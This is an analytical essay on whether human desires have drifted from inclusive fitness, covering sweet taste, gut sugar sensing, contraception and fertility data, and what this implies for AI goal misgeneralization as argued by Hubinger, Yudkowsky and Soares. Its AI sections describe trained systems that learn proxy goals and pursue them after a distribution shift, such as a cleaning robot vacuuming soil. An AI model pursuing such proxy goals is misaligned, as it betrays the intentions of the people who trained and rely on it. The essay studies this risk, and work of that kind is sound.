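# Human desires and inclusive fitness: how far a learned goal can stray from what produced it

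## Inclusive fitness and the argument built on it

In evolutionary biology, inclusive fitness measures how much an individual contributes genetically to later generations, both through its own offspring and through its effect on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by relatedness. Natural selection makes genes more common when their carriers do well on this measure, and it shaped the human brain along with the rest of the body. Yet people want sweet food, sex, children, music and a good reputation among their neighbours, and hardly anyone wants inclusive fitness itself. For most of history nobody had the concept, and the biologists who now teach it generally don't plan their lives around it.

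Writers on artificial intelligence are interested in this because AI developers train a system by repeatedly scoring its behaviour and adjusting it, rather than writing its goals in by hand. If selection for fitness produced creatures that want other things, then training a system on one quantity might produce a system that pursues another. How worrying that is depends partly on how far human desires have strayed from fitness, and the writers disagree about this. Some think they have strayed far and point to contraception, while others think they have stayed close, since most people still want children and eight billion people are alive. The writers also disagree about how much we can learn about machines from the human case.

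### Hamilton's rule

The simplest way to measure fitness is to count offspring. This measure makes it hard to explain why some animals help others in ways that reduce their own chances of reproducing, such as a ground squirrel whose alarm call warns its neighbours but draws a hawk's attention to the caller. In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out that a gene for such help can spread when r × B > C. Here C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, B is the number of extra offspring the recipient has as a result, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that both carry the same gene because they inherited it from a common ancestor. Relatedness is one half between full siblings, one quarter between half-siblings and one eighth between first cousins.

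Suppose a woman has one fewer child so that she can help her full sister raise more. C is 1 and r is ½, so the rule requires B to exceed 2. The reason is clear from counting copies of a rare gene that the woman carries. Her own child would have had a one-in-two chance of carrying it. Each extra niece or nephew has a one-in-four chance, because the sister has the gene with probability one half and passes it on with probability one half. Two extra nieces or nephews therefore carry half a copy on average, which only replaces what the woman gave up. Three carry three quarters of a copy, so the gene spreads. The break-even point is four extra children for a half-sister and eight for a first cousin.

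The same sum can be used to tally inclusive fitness. If the woman would have had three children without helping, and has two after helping, then three extra children for her sister bring her total to 2 + ½ × 3 = 3.5, which beats 3. The children her sister would have had anyway do not count. So a person without children does not automatically score zero, but an uncle who forgoes two children must add more than four to his siblings' families to come out ahead.

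A single family tree is poor evidence of fitness. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, follows the biologist Alan Grafen in denying that Darwinian fitness is the number of offspring an individual happens to produce. If two birds have identical wings and a storm kills one of them, natural selection has not favoured anything. Selection is differential reproduction that results from differences in design, and to call a trait an adaptation is to claim that it came about partly because of its advantage over the alternatives. A count of births in a modern city does not settle that historical claim, because the desires in question evolved among people who lived quite differently. Fitness is also comparative. A gene whose carriers leave two offspring becomes more common if carriers of rival genes leave one, and less common if they leave three.

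### Why animals execute adaptations

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, concluded that such a process does not produce animals that aim at fitness. They wrote that individual organisms "are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers" (quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, took the phrase for the title of his 11 November 2007 essay, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*.

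Tooby and Cosmides argue that selection operates across generations, by retaining genes for responses that on average increased fitness, so it cannot tailor an animal's behaviour to what would be best in a particular situation. An individual inherits the responses, such as hunger or fear of heights, but not the criterion by which they were selected. The LessWrong Wiki entry points out that if taste buds maximized fitness, people whose diets had too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant, which does not happen.

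A creature that aimed directly at fitness would also have been hard to build. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons. The first is the amount of thinking required. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, and do the same for every hazard and every meal, while a child who dislikes pain can skip the calculation. The second is missing information. Nothing early humans saw or heard revealed the existence of DNA, so a desire to spread it would have required an inborn model of what DNA is and how behaviour affects it. Humans can, however, sense food and pain directly. Selection could therefore rely on proxies, which are things that went along with fitness and that a brain could recognise and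 want in its place.

Maximizing fitness and executing adaptations predict different behaviour when the environment changes. A maximizer with the relevant information would change course, while an executor would carry on as before. Sea turtle hatchlings, for example, crawl toward the brighter horizon, which on a dark beach lies over the water. Beside a lit road they crawl inland and die. Biologists call such cases evolutionary mismatch. A critic may reply that the contrast confuses two levels of explanation. A chess program both executes instructions and maximizes its expected position, and perhaps fitness likewise explains why animals behave as they do, while adaptations explain how. This objection is partly right. Biologists often model foraging or mate choice as if the animal were maximizing fitness, and the models work well, but they do so because the environment resembles the one in which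 the behaviour evolved.

### The same pattern in a trained network

A neural network uses a large set of numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. Developers choose a training objective, which is a measure of the network's performance, and an automated process adjusts the parameters to improve it. The objective might be how often the network predicts the next word correctly or how many points it earns in a game. The usual method is gradient descent. A program measures the network's error on some examples, calculates which direction of change in each parameter would lower that error, and shifts every parameter slightly in that direction. It repeats this many times.

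A trained network has been scored only in the conditions that its training included. A change from those conditions to different ones is called a distribution shift, and what biologists call mismatch is one case of it. A network may keep all its skill after such a shift but use it to pursue the wrong goal, because it has learned a misgeneralized goal, which fits the training objective in training conditions but departs from it in new ones.

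Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary agent in a maze. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and in every training maze the doors are red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn the same reward, and no amount of further training in those mazes can separate them. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a door, or it may go just as competently to a red object. They also describe a cleaning robot that learns a proxy for cleaning the floor. Suppose it has come to want dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest dust to get is on the floor, so the robot cleans the floor and scores well. If it later finds a potted plant, it can satisfy the same desire by vacuuming up the soil, without cleaning the floor.

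This is possible, in their formal statement of the problem, because training selects parameters by how well the resulting behaviour scores. The goal inside the network affects the score only through behaviour, so gradient descent does not select between two networks that have different goals but behave identically in training.

The same 2019 paper contains an early form of the argument from evolution. It compares natural selection to the training process, inclusive fitness to the training objective, and human brains to the trained system. People have their own goals, and when they pursue them in novel ways, they can do very badly by the standard of fitness, as in the paper's example of deciding not to have children. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but say they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

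### The argument, premise by premise

Later writers drew stronger conclusions from it. Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin*, on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's, would be lethal. Points 15 and 16 are based on human evolution, as is a post by his colleague Nate Soares about the "sharp left turn", the moment when a system's abilities begin to carry over to domains far outside its training. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, dates that post to 2022 and treats it as an elaboration of part of Yudkowsky's list. Their combined argument is as follows.

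1. Natural selection scored human ancestors on one simple criterion, relative inclusive fitness, over a very long time.
2. This process produced general intelligence, and no other process is known to have done so.
3. The resulting minds do not contain the criterion as a goal. They contain proxies for it.
4. In ancestral conditions the proxies served the criterion well enough that behaviour did not reveal the difference.
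5. When human abilities grew, people satisfied the proxies in ways that did not serve fitness, and learning about fitness did not make them adopt it.
6. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respects that matter.

The conclusion is that even intensive training on an exact objective will not, by default, make a system keep pursuing that objective in new conditions, and that the failure is likely to come when the system is already very capable.

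The first premise is imprecise as biology. A commenter on *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, a critique of the argument, agrees that calling fitness "the objective" is sloppy shorthand but argues that the analogy still holds after the correction. The third premise is the core of point 16. Yudkowsky writes in the MIRI essay that humans do not explicitly pursue inclusive fitness, although the criterion was about as simple and exact as a criterion can be. He thinks this alone refutes any plan which assumes that optimizing on a simple concept produces a system that wants exactly that concept. He is right if the plan assumes a guarantee, because a single counterexample disproves a guarantee.

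In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares adds a step to the argument for the fifth premise. Apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good. They were incapable of the abstract reasoning needed to do either for the sake of fitness, so we learn little from their lack of interest in it. Their descendants are more informative, because they could follow the reasoning and still did not switch to pursuing fitness. They invented condoms, and they would resist anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food and told them to calculate fitness instead. Soares adds in a footnote that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace the shallow correlates of fitness they pursue with fitness itself.

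Point 15 is about when human behaviour diverged from inclusive fitness. Yudkowsky roughly estimates that farming arrived 40,000 years into the 50,000-year rise of modern humans, and even then behaviour did not diverge immediately. It diverged later, during a burst of technology that was very fast by the standards of natural selection, when many things changed at once: people gained contraception, reflected much more on themselves and were influenced much more by culture. An observer who had watched early humans for tens of thousands of years would have seen them eat, mate and raise children, and might have concluded that their behaviour matched fitness well. Yudkowsky expects the same with AI, where a quick gain in capability could break several safeguards at once.

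The argument depends mostly on the sixth premise. Yudkowsky foresees the reply that gradient descent differs from selection, for instance because genes are a narrow channel for specifying a brain. He complains that people who make this reply discount the one observed case in favour of evidence that is not about general intelligence. The complaint has some force, but we can't tell from a single case which of its features produced the outcome, and the narrow channel might be one of them. Both writers therefore also offer a mechanism. In points 21 and 22 Yudkowsky argues that failed predictions correct false beliefs, but nothing corrects a goal that agrees with the training objective on every case in training and disagrees elsewhere. Soares makes the same argument with the image of a well. He argues that many kinds of training slide a system toward good reasoning, but no comparable slope leads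 to the goals its developers intended. If they are right about this mechanism, the human case mainly illustrates it. Otherwise, the human case supports only the modest claim that a process can select hard for one thing and produce minds that want another.

In 2025 the two men restated the argument for general readers in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the book uses evolution as a cautionary tale against the intuition that repeatedly selecting an AI for friendly responses would yield a friendly AI. Soares used food as an example when he explained the book on the podcast Clearer Thinking. A liking for sweet and fatty things once led people to eat healthily, but then they invented Oreos, and a small difference between what people pursued and what had helped them became a large one. In the book's online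 supplement, *A lot of people want kids* answers the objection that many people do want children. It argues that such people care about a proxy, and that an AI which cared about human friendliness in the same way would not be good news. The claim about AI is a further one and needs its own defence.

### Four questions for each case

In this argument, the word "misaligned" covers three findings about humans: that fitness is absent from their goals, that their behaviour no longer serves it, and that they do not mind. Some of these can be true while others are false, so each human case in the following sections is examined with the same four questions.

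1. What exactly is desired?
2. How well did the desire serve fitness in ancestral conditions?
3. How well does it serve fitness now that it can be satisfied by other means?
4. Do people who learn of the gap want to close it?

Answering the first question requires finding out what people will accept as satisfying the desire. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a hypothetical treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery and makes the child immune to disease. It predicts that most parents would come to welcome the treatment. If so, parents want a healthy child, and copies of their genes have simply come with having one.

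The second and third questions compare the same desire in two environments, and the answers can differ greatly. Heading for the brighter horizon served the hatchlings very well on a dark beach but kills them beside a road. Evidence about the present is much easier to get. There are no birth records from the Pleistocene, so answers to the second question rely on living foragers, other primates and inference from the design of the trait.

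The fourth question does not apply to turtles or to the agent in the maze, which cannot learn what its reward was for. People can, which is why Soares relies on them so heavily. A person would count as closing the gap only if they changed their behaviour because fitness itself had come to matter to them. Someone who gives up sugar to live longer may happen to raise their fitness, but they do it for the sake of health, which is another thing people want anyway.

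Below, a "near miss" is a desire that lies close to fitness by one of these questions, and a "wide miss" is one that lies far from it. The question has to be stated each time, because a desire can be near by one and wide by another. The liking for sweetness, Soares's first example, served fitness well for a very long time but can now be satisfied with something that contains no calories.

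## The taste for sugar, and sweeteners without calories

Some taste cells on the tongue carry a receptor for sweetness made of two proteins, T1R2 and T1R3. When sugar binds to the receptor, the cell signals nearby nerve fibres, which carry the signal to the brain. Animals do not have to learn to like the sweet taste. *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference* (Tan, Sisti and colleagues, 2020) describes this wiring as fixed and notes that even mice that are not thirsty drink almost exclusively from a bottle of sugar water when the other bottle contains plain water.

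Learning shapes the desire for particular foods. Sterling (2018), in *Predictive regulation and human design*, describes how certain neurons release a pulse of dopamine when something turns out better than the brain predicted. The pulse strengthens the memory of what the animal did and makes the animal more likely to repeat it. People feel the pulse as a brief satisfaction. A child who tries honey for the first time finds it better than expected and looks for it again. Genes therefore supply the receptor and make its signal rewarding. Within-lifetime learning, meaning the changes that experience and reward make in one brain, attaches the desire to honey, figs or ice cream.

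In ancestral diets, a sweet taste usually meant ripe fruit or honey, which provided energy the body could use quickly. Energy was scarce, and Sterling notes that a human forager takes about twenty years to become a net producer of food. Sweetness was a convenient proxy for energy because the tongue can detect sugar in a second and nothing in the mouth measures calories.

### Cats and hummingbirds

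If animals like sweetness because it led their ancestors to energy, species that have no use for sugar should gradually lose the taste for it. Mutations eventually damage every gene, and selection removes the damaged copies only if the gene is useful. SAPIENS, an anthropology magazine, points out that monkeys, cattle, bats, lizards and fish all have the genes for the two sweet-receptor proteins, which suggests that the genes have been useful for hundreds of millions of years.

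Cats are an exception. According to *Cats and Carbohydrates*, a review of cat nutrition, they cannot tell sugar water from plain water, and researchers recording from the facial nerve found responses to salty, sour and bitter substances but none to sugar. Li, Li and colleagues (2005), in *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar*, traced this to the gene for T1R2, which in cats is a pseudogene, a damaged gene that no longer produces a working protein. Without T1R2, the two-part sweet receptor cannot form, and lions have the same defect.

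*Functional Analyses of Bitter Taste Receptors in Domestic Cats (Felis catus)* reports that the gene broke independently in several species that live on meat, which is less likely to be an accident than a single loss. The match with diet is imperfect, though. *A Matter of Taste*, a review of lost taste genes, lists the ferret and the Canadian otter as carnivores with an intact copy.

In birds, the taste for sugar has also come back. All birds seem to have lost the T1R2 gene after their lineage split from the other reptiles. But hummingbirds, which live mostly on nectar, detect sugar with a modified version of another receptor, which combines T1R1 with T1R3 and originally responded to amino acids, the building blocks of protein. Selection thus produced a sugar detector again in animals that depend on sugar.

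A liking for sweetness therefore very likely increased fitness in the past. But genetic change adapts taste to diet slowly, and cheap refined sugar has been around for only perhaps ten human generations.

### Supernormal stimuli

A supernormal stimulus triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural object does. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that an oystercatcher will try to sit on a giant model egg instead of its own. Real eggs differed only a little in size, so preferring the larger one did no harm and selection did not favor an upper limit.

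For our ancestors, choosing the sweeter of two fruits usually meant choosing the riper one, and hardly anyone could get enough sugar for the preference to become dangerous. Concentrated sugar is not entirely new, since honey is about four-fifths sugar, but honey was scarce and bees defended it. Tan and colleagues say that the average American ate less than 10 pounds of sugar a year in the 1800s and eats more than 100 today, which works out to roughly 500 calories a day.

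Ice cream is harder to explain than it looks, because it contains less sugar and fat than a mixture people could have made in the ancestral environment. It is typically about 20% sugar and 10% fat, while a mixture of equal parts honey and animal fat is about 41% sugar and 50% fat. Yudkowsky used to present ice cream as a combination of sugar, fat and salt beyond anything in that environment. A commenter on *I ate bear fat with honey and salt flakes*, a LessWrong post, recalls pointing out to him that this is false, since honey, animal fat and salt were all available.

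Ice cream does not have more of everything, and part of its advantage is probably that people can eat a whole bowl of it. Another commenter on the same post says that a meal of pure fat makes people feel sick, whereas cream is fat droplets dispersed in water and is much easier to digest. Cold also dulls sweetness, which is why melted ice cream can taste too sweet. The appeal of ice cream also goes beyond taste, because it contains real sugar and real fat. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* describes separate sensors for the two in the intestines of mice. When the researchers removed the sugar sensor, the nerve response to sugar vanished and the response to fat remained.

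Gizmodo's *Should we finally ditch artificial sweeteners for good* describes excess sugar as clearly linked to obesity, diabetes and heart disease. Sterling argues that human appetites evolved under scarcity and that two and a half centuries of abundance have brought obesity and diabetes, though he blames overconsumption in general, not just sugar.

Sugar's effect on reproduction is much less certain. Type 2 diabetes and heart disease mostly develop after people have had their children, and then reduce inclusive fitness mainly by depriving the family of a grandparent's help. Obesity can reduce fitness earlier, because it disrupts ovulation in some women and makes conception less likely. But cheap calories also keep people from starving. A person who eats a lot of sugar may well have as many children as anyone else, so the damage to fitness is probably much smaller than the damage to health.

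### The second sugar signal

Sucralose is a modified form of table sugar in which chlorine atoms replace three chemical groups. It tastes hundreds of times sweeter than sugar but supplies almost no energy, because most of it passes through the body unabsorbed. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses it as an example of a proxy that no longer tracks its target. In the usual account, natural selection made sweetness pleasant because sweet foods tended to supply energy, and chemists later produced the taste without the energy.

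Taste alone does not explain the appetite for sugar. Tan and colleagues let mice choose between glucose and the calorie-free sweetener acesulfame K, at concentrations the mice found equally attractive. At first the mice drank about equally from both bottles. Within 24 hours their preference had shifted sharply toward glucose, and by 48 hours they drank almost nothing else. Mice genetically altered so that they could not taste sweetness made the same switch, so something other than taste must have caused it.

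The researchers put sugar directly into the gut and found that neurons in the brainstem responded to it but not to the sweetener. The neurons stopped responding when the researchers cut the vagus nerve, which runs between the gut and the brain. In six other mice, the researchers made these neurons produce a toxin that blocks their output. The mice still preferred both sugar and sweetener to water, so their innate liking for sweetness was intact, but they no longer learned to prefer sugar to sweetener.

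Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022), in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, tested why mice prefer sugar to the sweetener sucralose. They bred mice in which one type of sensor cell in the intestine shuts down under green light, and threaded a flexible optical fibre into each animal's gut. The mice had already learned to prefer sucrose (table sugar) to sucralose. During a one-hour test under green light, ordinary mice with the same implant showed a 90.8% preference for sucrose, while the eight altered mice showed a 58.9% preference, close to indifference. The altered mice drank as much in total as before. A different group of mice drank more sucralose when the researchers used light to switch these cells on.

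Buchanan and colleagues found that sucralose in the gut does activate the vagus nerve, through a taste receptor and with ATP as the chemical messenger. Sugar enters the gut's sensor cells through the transport protein SGLT1 and makes them release glutamate. The preference for sucrose depends on this glutamate signal. When the team blocked it in four mice, the preference fell from 82.4% to 44.0%.

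The mouse gut therefore distinguishes sugar from a substitute that only tastes sweet. But the gut signal, like sweetness, is a proxy for energy. Tan and colleagues also tested a molecule that resembles glucose and enters through SGLT1 but that the body cannot burn. Mice came to prefer it to acesulfame K, just as they had with glucose. Fructose, which makes up the other half of table sugar and is common in fruit, does contain energy, yet it did not activate the glucose-sensing neurons or produce a preference.

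Tan and colleagues concluded from the first of these results that the system recognises the sugar molecule and not its calories. *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing* shows that this account is incomplete. In its experiments, mice strongly preferred flavours paired with infusions of glucose into the stomach to flavours paired with the unburnable imitation, even after surgery to bypass the first part of the intestine. Glucose infused into the vein that leads from the gut to the liver also raised dopamine, while the imitation did not. The two sets of results are compatible, because mice can prefer the imitation to a sweetener, as Tan and colleagues found, and still prefer glucose to the imitation. Apparently at least one further signal depends on the body's use of the sugar, so the whole system tracks energy more closely than either taste or SGLT1 does alone.

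Some details remain in dispute. *Learning of food preferences*, a review of this research, cites several studies in which animals still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose after surgeons cut the vagus nerve below the diaphragm. It is also unclear how much of this applies to people. Buchanan and colleagues grew gut tissue from one human donor and found that it released glutamate in response to sucrose but not sucralose. Charles Zuker, the senior scientist on the 2020 mouse study, believes that people have essentially the same pathway, according to his employer, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. But *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* warns that the animal results do not establish what determines children's food choices.

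If Zuker is right, the sucralose example is weaker in one respect than it is usually made out to be, because selection added further checks to the liking for sweetness. Sweetness alone does not fully satisfy these checks, and a substance that passed them all would have to be very much like sugar. The checks evolved where the danger was too little energy. In a supermarket, they steer people away from a harmless substitute and back to the sugar that damages their health. Once conditions have changed, a system can serve fitness less well because it follows its ancestral target more closely.

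### Could an observer have predicted ice cream?

The book also uses food to argue that knowing how an AI was trained would not reveal what it would want. Signore Galilei's *I ate bear fat, to prove a point* (2025) retells the passage, in which aliens study early humans and learn that their taste buds reward sugar, fat and salt. The aliens predict that future humans will enjoy raw bear fat covered with honey and sprinkled with salt flakes, but they don't foresee ice cream.

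Signore Galilei noticed that the argument assumes the aliens' dish would be a failure, bought a jar of rendered bear fat from a company in Vermont, and served it with honey and salt at a gathering of bloggers. Six of the roughly ten people who tried it filled in a survey. According to the copy of the post on LessWrong, two preferred the bear fat to ice cream, three preferred ice cream, and one gave both full marks. Each averaged 8.5 out of 10. The scores show that the aliens' prediction was not absurd, but they are weak evidence about the general public, since the tasters were volunteers, many of them surely knew why the dish was being served, and they were rating ice cream from memory.

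Some readers argued in the comments that practical constraints explain the rest. Bears are dangerous and nearly impossible to farm, while a cow yields fat every day without being killed. Aliens who knew this could have guessed that people would make their treats from milk and plant sugar. If people liked the bear fat better and ate ice cream only because it was easier to produce, the example would work against the book, because greater power over nature would bring people closer to the prediction. According to the book, a mind's preferences should become stranger as its options increase.

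Others replied that such explanations are easy to produce once one knows the answer. This is a fair complaint, since nobody in the discussion made a comparable prediction about something they did not already know. One commenter also pointed out that the hard part for the aliens is ranking sweet and fatty foods against each other. The disagreement shrinks if the aliens only have to predict the kind of food people would like. Anyone who understood the tongue and gut could have predicted that it would be energy-dense, sweet and fatty. The choice of frozen cream over honeyed tallow or maple-glazed bacon depends on farming, refrigeration and fashion as well as on taste. An observer worried about human health would not have needed that detail to predict that people would overeat sugar and fat once these became cheap.

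Sucralose tests the book's claim better than ice cream does, because here the aliens could be wrong about the kind of thing humans would want. If they had reasoned only that selection rewarded obtaining energy, they would have predicted that nobody would buy a sweet drink without calories. To foresee diet cola, they would have had to know that the desire for sugar is tied partly to a receptor on the tongue, that other molecules fit the receptor, and that people might one day have more energy than they want. Knowing what a process selected for is thus a poor guide by itself, though it helps a great deal to understand the mechanism that resulted. The book's broader claim, that unforeseen complications tend to ruin such predictions, needs more support than examples about food.

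### Sweetness by the four questions

Most people would say that what they desire in sugar is its taste, and they would be partly right. If humans resemble mice, they also come to want whatever flavours their gut has associated with glucose. Neither desire is for energy itself, let alone descendants, so by the first question the liking for sweetness is far from fitness.

By the second question, the taste for sugar is a near miss. The evidence comes from the history of the sweet receptor in many species, not from birth counts among early humans, but the repeated loss of sweet taste in meat-eaters and its return in hummingbirds are hard to explain if the taste made no difference to survival or reproduction.

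The answer to the third question depends on what people eat. Sugar in modern quantities clearly harms health, and probably reduces fitness by less. Sucralose doesn't provide the energy that sweetness used to indicate, but someone who already eats too much loses nothing by going without it. Replacing sugar with sucralose might even improve fitness slightly, although Gizmodo notes that there isn't enough evidence that sweeteners help people keep weight off, and that they might contribute to the conditions they are supposed to prevent. A taste can therefore lose its connection with energy without any measurable loss of fitness, and the sucralose example proves only that the connection has been lost.

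Many people change their habits when they learn what sugar does to them, and some find that their tastes change too. One commenter on the bear-fat post describes gorging on sweets, feeling terrible and eventually finding frosting disgusting. But the commenter changed in order to feel well, and people who switch to diet drinks generally do so for their health or their looks. They keep the sweetness without the energy that made it worth liking, much as couples who use contraception keep the sex without the pregnancy. By the fourth question, then, the liking for sweetness is a wide miss, because hardly anyone who learns why it evolved wants to bring it back into line with fitness for fitness's sake.

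## Contraception and small families

Contraception separates sex from reproduction, much as sucralose separates sweetness from calories. A gut sensor steers mice back to real sugar, but sex has no similar check. The brain can't detect, in the days after intercourse, whether an egg has been fertilised, and not having a child doesn't make a couple lose their desire for sex, even after ten years on the pill.

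Until recently such a check would have been useless. Attraction brings two animals together, pleasure rewards them for mating, and some matings end in conception. Pregnancy then proceeds without any further decision. Sexual desire therefore served as a proxy for conception. Genes that made their carriers keener on sex ended up in more offspring, and neither parent had to know where offspring come from or want any.

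Sexual desire alone was never enough for raising a child. A newborn dies within days if nobody feeds it, so our ancestors also needed a desire to care for their babies. Contraception interferes only with the step from intercourse to conception and leaves the desire to care for children intact.

### How far births have fallen

In *World Family Planning 2022*, the United Nations estimated that about 870 million of the world's 1.9 billion women aged 15 to 49 were using modern contraception in 2021. About 90 million more used traditional methods such as withdrawal.

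Demographers measure births by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. Replacement, the rate that keeps a population stable without migration, is about 2.1 in a country where few children die. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the global rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think it has since fallen further. In the abstract of their August 2026 paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they conclude that humanity is now likely below replacement for the first time.

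IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* reports that the two economists put global replacement closer to 2.20, because more children die young in poor countries. In the UN's central projection, fertility does not fall below that level for another two decades. According to *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, the economists don't insist on the exact year, since the gap between fertility and replacement is a few hundredths of a child and the error in the birth statistics may be larger.

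Fertility in some countries is far below replacement. MUFG's *Startling Math of TFR* (2026) lists UN estimates for the twenty largest economies, and only Saudi Arabia is above the replacement rate of 2.1. South Korea is lowest, at 0.76. If that rate lasted, 100 South Koreans would have about 38 children and 14 grandchildren between them. Thailand, which is not a rich country, has a rate of 0.8, according to Fernández-Villaverde in an interview with Thompson, *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*.

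People wanted small families before modern contraception made them much easier to achieve. *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) dates the first clear fall in fertility to between 1880 and 1920 in most of Europe and North America, and to the start of the nineteenth century in France. The pill went on sale in 1960. American fertility fell until the mid-1930s, rose to a peak in the late 1950s and then fell below replacement by the mid-1970s. Before the pill, couples who wanted fewer children evidently managed it with withdrawal, abstinence and abortion, and couples who wanted more had them even though contraceptives were on sale.

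This is a problem for the version of the argument in which sexual desire produced children until contraception broke the connection. Yudkowsky's description of a burst of technology is still roughly right about the speed of the change, since a century and a half is only five or six generations. But we also have to explain why people wanted fewer children.

### Did foragers already limit their families?

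Kaj Sotala thinks people have always wanted to limit the size of their families. In his critique of the evolution argument, *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, he argues that even if contraceptives are new, parents could always kill a newborn or neglect it.

The textbook *The Anthropology of Childhood* reports infanticide in several societies. The Ache, who forage in Paraguay, dispose of about a fifth of their children. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allow three children per family and leave any others in the jungle. Ayoreo mothers in Bolivia often bury babies born before a settled marriage. Two fieldworkers recorded 141 births among the Ayoreo, 54 of which ended in infanticide.

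Sotala infers that selection gave people several desires and a way of weighing them according to circumstances. Farmers, who can put children to work, have more of them than foragers, who find them a burden. He also cites the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is returning modern people to the habits of foragers. If this is right, a couple in Seoul who stop at one child are weighing their desires much as their distant ancestors did.

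The anthropology of birth spacing supports part of this account. Foragers have their children far apart, but much of the spacing happens without any decision about family size. Kaplan and colleagues describe how breastfeeding and a shortage of food each make conception less likely. A mother who nurses a weak child for an extra year postpones the next birth whether or not she has a number of children in mind. Better-fed women conceive sooner, so when nearly all wealth is food, fertility rises and falls with what the family can support.

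Deliberate choice also has some influence. According to *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, !Kung mothers in the Kalahari carry their children for longer where there are many predators, and so conceive the next child later. They are protecting the child they have, and the wider spacing between births may be only a side effect.

Forager families were also small only compared with farmers' families. If half of all children died before adulthood, which is roughly what anthropologists find among foragers, women had to average more than four births, several times the South Korean rate, just to keep the population from shrinking. Hanson's suggestion would have to explain why people with forager preferences, whose children almost all survive, have far fewer children than foragers raised to adulthood.

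Limiting births probably did increase the number of surviving descendants in some cases in the past. A mother who kept a second baby while she still had a toddler to carry might have lost both. But Jones and Bliege Bird (2013) note in *The marginal valuation of fertility* that theory predicts an intermediate number of births to be best, and that human data have given this little support. Even among the !Kung and the Ache, people with more births tended to end up with more grandchildren. Such comparisons can mislead, because a strong, well-fed woman may have many babies and also keep most of them alive, which hides the harm an extra baby would do in a weaker woman's family.

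In the comments on Sotala's essay, a reader called leogao accepts most of his history but not his conclusion. In leogao's view, human drives have not changed but now result in fewer and fewer children, and that is enough to support the argument from evolution. Sotala agrees that a behaviour can persist after it has stopped doing what it evolved to do. But he rejects the claim that human behaviour has become unrecognisable by the standard of its origins, pointing out that most people still want children and that birth rates have been falling for only a short time.

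Both can be right because they address different questions. An evolved way of weighing desires can work exactly as it did 50,000 years ago and yet produce family sizes that no longer serve fitness. Researchers have to count descendants to find out whether small families still serve fitness.

### Would fewer, better-provided children leave more descendants?

A small family could in principle be the best strategy for spreading genes. Parents have limited time and money, so each extra child leaves less for the others. Biologists call this the trade-off between the number and the quality of offspring, where quality means a child's ability to survive and reproduce. If children who received more from their parents went on to have many more children of their own, parents who stopped at two might end up with more descendants than parents who had five.

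Stopping at two children gives parents more grandchildren only if extra siblings would greatly reduce each child's own reproduction. Suppose each child in a family of two has g children, which makes 2g grandchildren. With a third child, the parents have fewer grandchildren only if the three average less than two thirds of g children each. With a fourth, the average must be less than half of g. A slightly worse education would not reduce each child's reproduction that much.

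That may have happened where many children died. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* uses church registers to follow three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. It reports a trade-off between the number of children and their quality before modern health care.

In a 1995 study, Hillard Kaplan and three colleagues looked for a similar effect in a modern city, Albuquerque, New Mexico. Between July 1990 and July 1993, interviewers carried out 7,107 short interviews and 1,325 longer ones with men there, asking how many children and grandchildren they had. Men with more children had more grandchildren, and the number of grandchildren did not peak at a small family size. Kaplan and colleagues call the sample representative, but a later Swedish team describes it as an opportunistic sample of men at service stations.

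Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) had much better data for *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*. They started with 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to find all their biological descendants born by the end of 2009. By then, essentially all of the cohort's children and grandchildren had been born, along with some great-grandchildren.

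To combine the generations, the researchers estimated how many more children each living descendant would have, based on age, sex and existing children. They multiplied each estimate by the descendant's relatedness to the original person (½ for a child, ¼ for a grandchild and ⅛ for a great-grandchild) and added up the results. The sum estimates how many more times living descendants will pass on the original person's genes.

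Estimated fitness rose in an almost straight line with each additional child, without flattening even among the largest families. If small families were the better strategy, it should have peaked near the cohort's average of 1.7 children. The pattern was the same for cohort members from high-status and low-status homes. The number of children alone accounted for 71% of the variation.

Growing up in a small family did bring social and economic benefits. Compared with people from families of seven or more, those with at most one sibling had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher, were much more likely to enter university and earned more as adults. Some of these advantages lasted into their grandchildren's generation, and the educational ones were largest in families that already had high status. But Goodman and colleagues found no sign that these advantages led the descendants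 of small families to have more children.

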